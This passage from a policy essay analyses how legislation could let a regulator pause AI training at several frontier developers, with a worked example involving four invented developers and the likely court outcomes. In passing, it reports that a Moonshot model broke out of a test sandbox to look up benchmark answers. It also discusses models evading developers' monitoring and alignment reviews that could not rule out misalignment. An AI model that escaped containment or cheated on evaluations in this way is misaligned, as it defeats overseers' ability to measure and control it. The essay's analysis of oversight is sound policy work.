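Under those later provisions, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power.

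A bound like this could produce a pause without any pause designation. If CAISI limited every covered company to its current level of computing power, it would not have to explain why it picked one rival over another, or prove that any of them was about to cross a threshold. MetLife wanted FSOC to consider rules for a whole activity for much the same reason. A developer could still challenge the limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The quoted words readily cover slowing growth, but it is harder to read them as allowing a bound of zero. If Congress wants CAISI to be able to stop growth altogether, it would be safer to say so in the statute.

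None of the three bills is law. The table shows what each could do if Congress passed it, alongside existing laws.

| Law or bill | How it reaches a developer | Who has the burden of proof | Could it stop training? | Could it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption from computing power, or designation of a model | The provider above the threshold, the Commission otherwise | No | Yes, in the EU, by a separate decision |
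| California, New York and Illinois | Stated criteria | The state, if it sues | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Stated criteria, then emergency orders about particular models | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for up to 90 days per final order | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Probably the developer | Not through licensing | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders, testing and bounds on growth | Not yet clear | Probably | Yes |

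No law or bill in the table clearly combines a power to stop training with a presumption that would let a regulator name several rivals quickly. The EU has such a presumption but no power to stop training. The FRONTIER Act could stop training, but it puts the burden of proof on the government.

### Why the legislature has to choose

A regulator that wanted a presumption would need legislation to create it. US law puts the burden of proof in formal agency hearings on whoever wants the order, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Labor Department once had a rule that a miner or dock worker claiming disability benefits should win if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) because it effectively shifted the burden of persuasion to the employer. A regulator can still publish the facts that worry it, such as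 a large stock of chips, and expect developers to respond. But if the evidence were evenly balanced, the regulator would lose. In the EU too, the Commission could put the burden on ByteDance only because the DMA placed it there.

Congress has much more freedom to create presumptions. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld presumptions that helped coal miners claim benefits for lung disease. It required only some rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed. Computing power would pass that test today, since the most capable models generally take a great deal of it. A presumption based on computing power would make each designation quicker to defend, since the regulator would not need a separate forecast for every developer.

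The connection between training compute and danger can weaken, though, as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when Congress passes the law, and better methods halve that number every year. Two years later, training the same model takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶.

AI laws differ in how their thresholds and definitions can be updated. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold, up or down, when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In California, a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but never lower them, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation. It also tells the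 regulator to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, which would usually be a reason to lower the thresholds. The ban on lowering them protects small companies from falling under the law as computing gets cheaper, but it would prevent a pause regulator from extending the law to dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

Congress could also limit how long a presumption lasts. It might let the regulator rely on computing power for the first 45 days of a pause, while the regulator collects evidence from each developer. After that, the regulator would have to prove its case against any developer that contests the pause. This would let the regulator act before it had much evidence, without keeping developers paused for months based only on a computing threshold that Congress had set years before.

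## A worked example: naming four developers bound by a pause

The law, the four developers and their figures in this example are invented. The courts' questions are inferences from the rulings on MetLife, ByteDance and Meta.

Developer A tells the regulator that its newest model solves 91 percent of the tasks on an official hacking test, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real software. The law sets the capability threshold at 80 percent. The regulator proposes to stop all large training runs at A and three rivals for six weeks to check whether they could keep a more capable model under control.

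| Developer | Score of its best model | Training in the past year (operations) | What else the regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 4 × 10²⁷ | A reported the result itself |
| B | 88% | 3 × 10²⁷ | The regulator ran the test |
| C | 62% | 6 × 10²⁶ | C's current training run ends in four weeks |
| D | 76%, after a recent change | 2 × 10²⁷ | D says it removed hacking material from its training data |

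Each court reviews a version of the law that resembles the designation law it already knows. Under the US version, modelled on section 113, the regulator may name a developer if its further training could threaten public safety. The regulator must consider a list of risk-related factors, and it has promised in its guidance to assess how likely each developer is to cross the threshold during the pause or, if already past it, to go further.

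The EU version follows the DMA and presumes that a developer can cross the threshold if it used more than 10²⁷ operations for training in the past year, which covers A, B and D. All three can try to rebut the presumption. C is below the cutoff, so the regulator has to investigate and prove that C can cross the threshold.

### Choosing the published criterion

A legislature could use a measure other than computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt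 common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Mowshowitz quoted a post in which an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, explained why this might be better than counting computing power. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

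Within weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool but saw problems with using it as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do things like write code and solve science problems, so it leaves out what that stage adds. In one of Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on an index of overall capability, while o3 scored 149. In another, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

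Kaplan also thought the number was easy to game, because a developer can change it by setting up training differently or reformatting the evaluation. A limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. This would be a serious problem for a regulator that has to choose between rivals. The regulator could solve it by running every model on the same secret text, but that test still wouldn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

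A court following Collyer would ask whether the regulator had followed its published criteria and explained any change, not whether it had chosen the best possible measure. The General Court would start from the cutoff in the law. Unless it challenged the law itself, a developer arguing that computing power is a crude measure would probably fail, as ByteDance did with its policy arguments.

Meta won the Marketplace case after reducing the count of power sellers to zero, which is a practical reason to take Kaplan's warning seriously. The regulator in this example therefore decides whom to examine based on the past year's computing power, which nobody can alter afterwards. It runs its own hacking test to find out what the models can do. The law also defines training to include reinforcement learning, since otherwise a developer could spend the six weeks improving a model it already had.

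### The evidence on each developer

A's own report is strong evidence in both courts, partly because the threshold is a test score. A threshold in more general terms can leave even well-informed people unsure whether a model has crossed it. METR saw a good deal of private information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but could not settle whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought it plausible that they had, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low.

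B might argue that its 88 percent overstates what its model can do, because models sometimes cheat on tests. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of a closed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. But this would be a weak defence on a hacking test, since breaking out itself takes hacking skill. The regulator should still record that it gave A's and B's models the same tools and number of attempts. One evaluator can do this for several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with a one-month assessment window, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

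C has not crossed the threshold, so the regulator must forecast whether it will. C's last three models scored 21, 41 and 62 percent. If the next one improves by about the same amount, it will score around 82 percent, just above the threshold. The regulator concludes that C is somewhat more likely than not to cross it when the current run ends.

Three scores are limited evidence for a trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". C could argue that this makes any straight-line projection unreliable, but a sudden change could also take C far past 80 percent. Moonshot's score on its own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 percent for K3 to 81 percent for K3.1 Pro, released in October. A regulator that had projected a gentle trend from K3 would have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro's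 ability to exploit such flaws.

The regulator has made a prediction about C, which FSOC did not do for MetLife, and C can challenge it by explaining why C's progress is likely to slow. US judges would probably defer somewhat to the regulator's forecast. The General Court would be harder to satisfy, because no legal presumption applies to C and the regulator would have to establish that its prediction is sound.

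### D's change to its model

D exceeds the cutoff for computing power. Three weeks before the regulator gave notice, D removed material about cyberattacks from its training data and retrained its model, which now scores 76 percent. D says it therefore should not be named.

Similarly, Moonshot announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. According to Constantin, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test, and the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released version was still far better at hacking than K3.

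Whether such a change matters depends partly on the threshold. If the threshold on Moonshot's test were 80 percent, the released model would still be over it. If it were 85 percent, the cuts would have taken the model below it, while a rival DeepSeek model, which scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, would have stayed just above.

The regulator would also want to know what happened to the more dangerous version. Moonshot had such a version to test, so a developer can release a less dangerous model and still keep the more dangerous one. Moonshot was also about to publish K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can train the model further and might restore some of what the developer left out. According to the Kimi announcement, K3.1 Pro is itself K3 with far more of the later stage of training. Its loss before that stage should therefore be about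 the same as K3's, so a perplexity limit would probably have missed the whole jump in hacking ability.

For a pause on training, what D could train next matters most. Removing hacking material from one model does not reduce D's computing power or its staff's skill. The regulator writes a page saying so, and notes that D has not disclosed its score before the change or said whether it kept the earlier version. The regulator does not know when D's next large run is due to start.

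That page should meet the General Court's requirement that the regulator examine a material recent change. D has the burden of proof and has submitted nothing that makes it highly plausible that D could not cross the threshold. But in the US version the same lack of evidence helps D, because the regulator promised to assess how likely D was to cross the threshold during the pause and has shown only that D is large.

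### From a high score to serious harm

A training pause would not affect A's existing model, which already scores 91 percent. The regulator therefore has to explain how stopping the next training run would prevent harm, not just describe what a good hacker could do.

Anthropic's report suggests a way to set out such an argument. It divides the case that Anthropic's models are safe from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that safeguards would probably stop certain kinds of harm. A reader who rejects one claim can see which others depend on it.

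The regulator's argument about A has five steps:

1. A would use its current model to help train a better one.
2. The better model would be more capable of breaking into protected systems.
3. A would run it on its own computers before releasing it, as developers normally do.
4. The model might get past A's monitoring, or a thief might copy it.
5. Either could lead to attacks on hospitals or power grids.

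The pause is supposed to interrupt this before step 2, giving A six weeks to fix its monitoring and security while the regulator tests them. A can answer specific claims like these, for example by showing that its next model will run only on computers with no outside connection, which would make step 4 less likely.

A court following Collyer would want some explanation of each step and at least a rough estimate of the damage. The regulator uses a figure of $500 billion for a very serious attack. The General Court might well want this argument for C, but would not need it for A, B or D, because the legislature made the connection when it wrote the presumption.

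### How likely the harm is

The regulator knows that A has crossed the threshold but knows much less about how likely a catastrophe is. The best evidence any outsider has on a similar question comes from METR's work on Anthropic, and that evidence is fairly weak.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

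This evidence is awkward for a developer to use against a pause. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, that reason gets weaker as the model approaches a capability threshold. The evidence is also awkward for the regulator, because finding that nobody can rule out misalignment doesn't show that misalignment is likely.

METR had reached a similar view of the earlier February edition in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A regulator could likewise lose in a US court if it reached the right conclusion but did not adequately support it.

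*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why better numbers are hard to get. Researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass the test. Anthropic rates the risk in words, and by August its rating had risen from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

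The same article reports that Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but for eleven months they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. If A cites its safeguards, the regulator should therefore ask for evidence that they were running on every route to the model.

The regulator estimates that, without a pause, the chance of a $500 billion attack resulting from the four developers' next models is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. The range is very wide, but Collyer did not require precision. The regulator can keep its promise to assess likelihood by giving the range, explaining what would narrow it, and saying how each developer contributes to the risk. It has done this for A, B and C, but for D it has written only that a developer of this size could train a dangerous model, which is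 also true of A and B.

Where the presumption applied, the General Court would look at whether a developer had shown it was highly plausible that the developer could not cross the threshold, which A and B have already crossed. The court would not then ask the regulator for a probability.

### What six weeks would cost

A pause on training does not stop developers from selling their existing models, so six weeks' revenue would overstate the loss. The main costs are probably idle chips and the extra sales a better model would have brought in.

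The low estimate assumes that the next model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, that the pause delays this by exactly six weeks, and that the developer finds other uses for its chips. The high estimate assumes a 40 percent increase and adds the full cost of the idle chips, which the regulator estimates at another 40 percent of revenue. For A, which earns $500 million a week, the low estimate is 6 × $500 million × 10 percent, or $300 million, and the high estimate is 6 × $500 million × 80 percent, or $2.4 billion.

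| Developer | Weekly revenue (invented) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million | $300 million | $2.4 billion |
| B | $250 million | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| C | $100 million | $60 million | $480 million |
| D | $50 million | $30 million | $240 million |
| All four | $900 million | $540 million | $4.32 billion |

A real figure gives some support to the assumption about chips. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists deals by Anthropic for $500 billion of computing power. If the deals ran for ten years and a fifth of the capacity went to large training runs, that fifth would cost about $190 million a week, close to the $200 million used in the estimate for A. Both the ten years and the fifth are guesses, so the regulator should ask each developer for its contracts.

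Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when it announced in November that it would delay pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence about the cost of a compulsory pause, because Anthropic chose its own timing, kept doing other research, and announced several policies on the same day.

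The estimates leave out losses to users who would have benefited from better models sooner. They also assume that the developers keep their places in the market, which is reasonable only if the regulator has named all the close rivals.

A court following Collyer would ask whether the regulator had considered cost at all, and especially whether the pause might increase the danger it was meant to reduce. C might say that it would have to cut its security team to survive six weeks without progress. The regulator would need to answer this, perhaps by noting that the likely cost to C is less than five weeks' revenue even on the high estimate. In the EU version, cost would not help a developer rebut the presumption, but it would matter more if the developer challenged the law as disproportionate or asked for interim relief.

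### What six weeks would gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is acting alone and delaying only pretraining. The rest of its research continues, and its rivals don't have to stop anything.

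The regulator can't just multiply those days by four. Its pause would also bind A's main rivals and cover reinforcement learning, so it should gain more days than Anthropic's delay. But researchers could still use existing models to plan the next ones, so it would probably gain fewer than the full 42 days. If the four-company pause gained only 3 days, each day would cost between $180 million and $1.44 billion. If it gained 42 days, each would cost between $13 million and about $100 million. The regulator should run the model again with its own proposal before relying on either range.

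The regulator should also run the model without each developer in turn. Suppose the pause gains 20 days with all four developers but only 8 without C, because C would finish its run and carry on. Binding C then accounts for 12 of the 20 days, although C is only the third-largest developer. That would be a good answer if C objected that it was too small to be worth binding.

The value of a delay depends mainly on what people do with it. If the developers used the six weeks to fix faults that account for a tenth of the risk, the pause would reduce the chance of an attack by between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points. For an attack that does $500 billion of damage, that reduction is worth between $100 million and $2.5 billion. The pause would cost between $540 million and $4.32 billion. Because the two ranges overlap, neither the regulator nor the developers can show whether the pause is worth its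 cost.

 

The designations could still survive in a US court, because Collyer required FSOC to consider cost, not to prove a net benefit. The regulator could give its ranges and explain that it puts more weight on the upper end of the risk because nobody can reverse a catastrophe.

The developers might also propose a different measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would slow only moderately, because it would continue with the best model already in use. Even so, a short wait after every new model seems to gain more time than a single six-week delay by one company. The regulator would be prudent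 to explain why a waiting period would come too late for C's current run.

### The hearing and the reasons

The regulator sends all four developers its evidence and proposed reasons on the same day. The law stops their large training runs from that day, and the first two weeks count towards the six. The developers have a week to reply, the regulator hears them on the tenth day, and it decides on the fourteenth.

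Showing B, C and D everything that A has disclosed would be difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which would give a rival particular reason to want to see it.

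The regulator can avoid most of this problem by basing each designation on evidence about that developer. It names B because B's model scored 88 percent, not because B resembles A. Its forecast for C uses C's scores and schedule. B and C can then respond fully without learning how A trained its model.

In the US, the regulator gives notice before the six-week designation but not before the two-week stop. It therefore records that it could not wait because A and B might rush to start new runs and C's current run would end in four weeks. In the EU, a developer that did not see a piece of evidence would also have to show that seeing it might have changed the decision.

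The regulator then writes separate reasons for each developer. Amodei has called for a well-defined process so that officials can't make arbitrary, secretive decisions about blocking models. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block them, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Both points seem right. The regulator still has to make a judgment about C, but its written reasons let C see what that judgment was.

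| Step | A court following *MetLife* would ask | The General Court would ask | The regulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Did the regulator follow its guidance? | Is the developer above the legal cutoff? | It followed the guidance except for D; only C is below the cutoff |
| Evidence | Does it support a prediction about this developer? | Did the regulator examine recent changes, and prove its case where no presumption applies? | Test scores for A and B, a forecast for C, size and a page on the change for D |
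| Path to harm | How would further training cause damage? | The same, but only for C | Five steps, ending in a $500 billion attack |
| Likelihood | Did the regulator assess it as promised? | Has the developer made it highly plausible that it can't cross the threshold? | A wide range, with nothing specific to D |
| Cost | Did the regulator consider it, including any added danger? | Not relevant to the presumption | $540 million to $4.32 billion for all four |
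| Hearing | Did each developer get notice, or was there real urgency? | Could each developer comment, and might that have changed the result? | Two weeks, with each developer seeing its own evidence |
| Reasons | Did the regulator give rational reasons at the time? | Are specific reasons in the decision itself? | Yes for A, B and C; D's reasons omit likelihood |

### Which designations would survive

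A's designation would probably survive in both courts. A itself reported the result, and the regulator has explained why a further run is dangerous and considered what the pause would cost. A's best argument is that the pause achieves too little, but both courts would be reluctant to replace the regulator's judgment with their own on that question.

B's designation would probably survive too. The test result is nearly as strong evidence as an admission, if the regulator can show it tested A and B in the same way. If B found a serious flaw in the test, a US judge might rescind the designation because the regulator would have lost its main reason for it. In the EU, B would still be above the computing-power cutoff and would have to rebut the presumption.

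C's designation is a closer call. It would probably survive under the US version, because the regulator made a specific forecast, gave C a chance to answer it, and explained why C's run mattered to the whole pause. It would probably fail under the EU version, which requires an investigation of any developer below the cutoff, because two weeks of correspondence about three test scores is unlikely to count as an investigation. The regulator could have avoided this problem by starting to investigate C months earlier, before A's model crossed the threshold.

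D's designation would probably have the opposite outcome. The General Court would likely uphold it, because D is above the cutoff, the regulator examined the change, and D left out the information that might have helped it. A US court would probably rescind it because the regulator promised to assess likelihood and then relied on size, the same kind of error that won MetLife its case. The regulator could argue that the error was harmless, but it would struggle to show that it would clearly have named D anyway, because it did not know whether D had a training run planned.

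The regulator might repair D's designation if it had D's score before the change and the date of its next run. Moonshot published the earlier score for K3.1 Pro without any regulator asking. If D's earlier model had scored 88 percent and its next run was due to start within the six weeks, the designation would probably survive in both courts. The regulator would have little reason to name D if it had no run planned until the following year.
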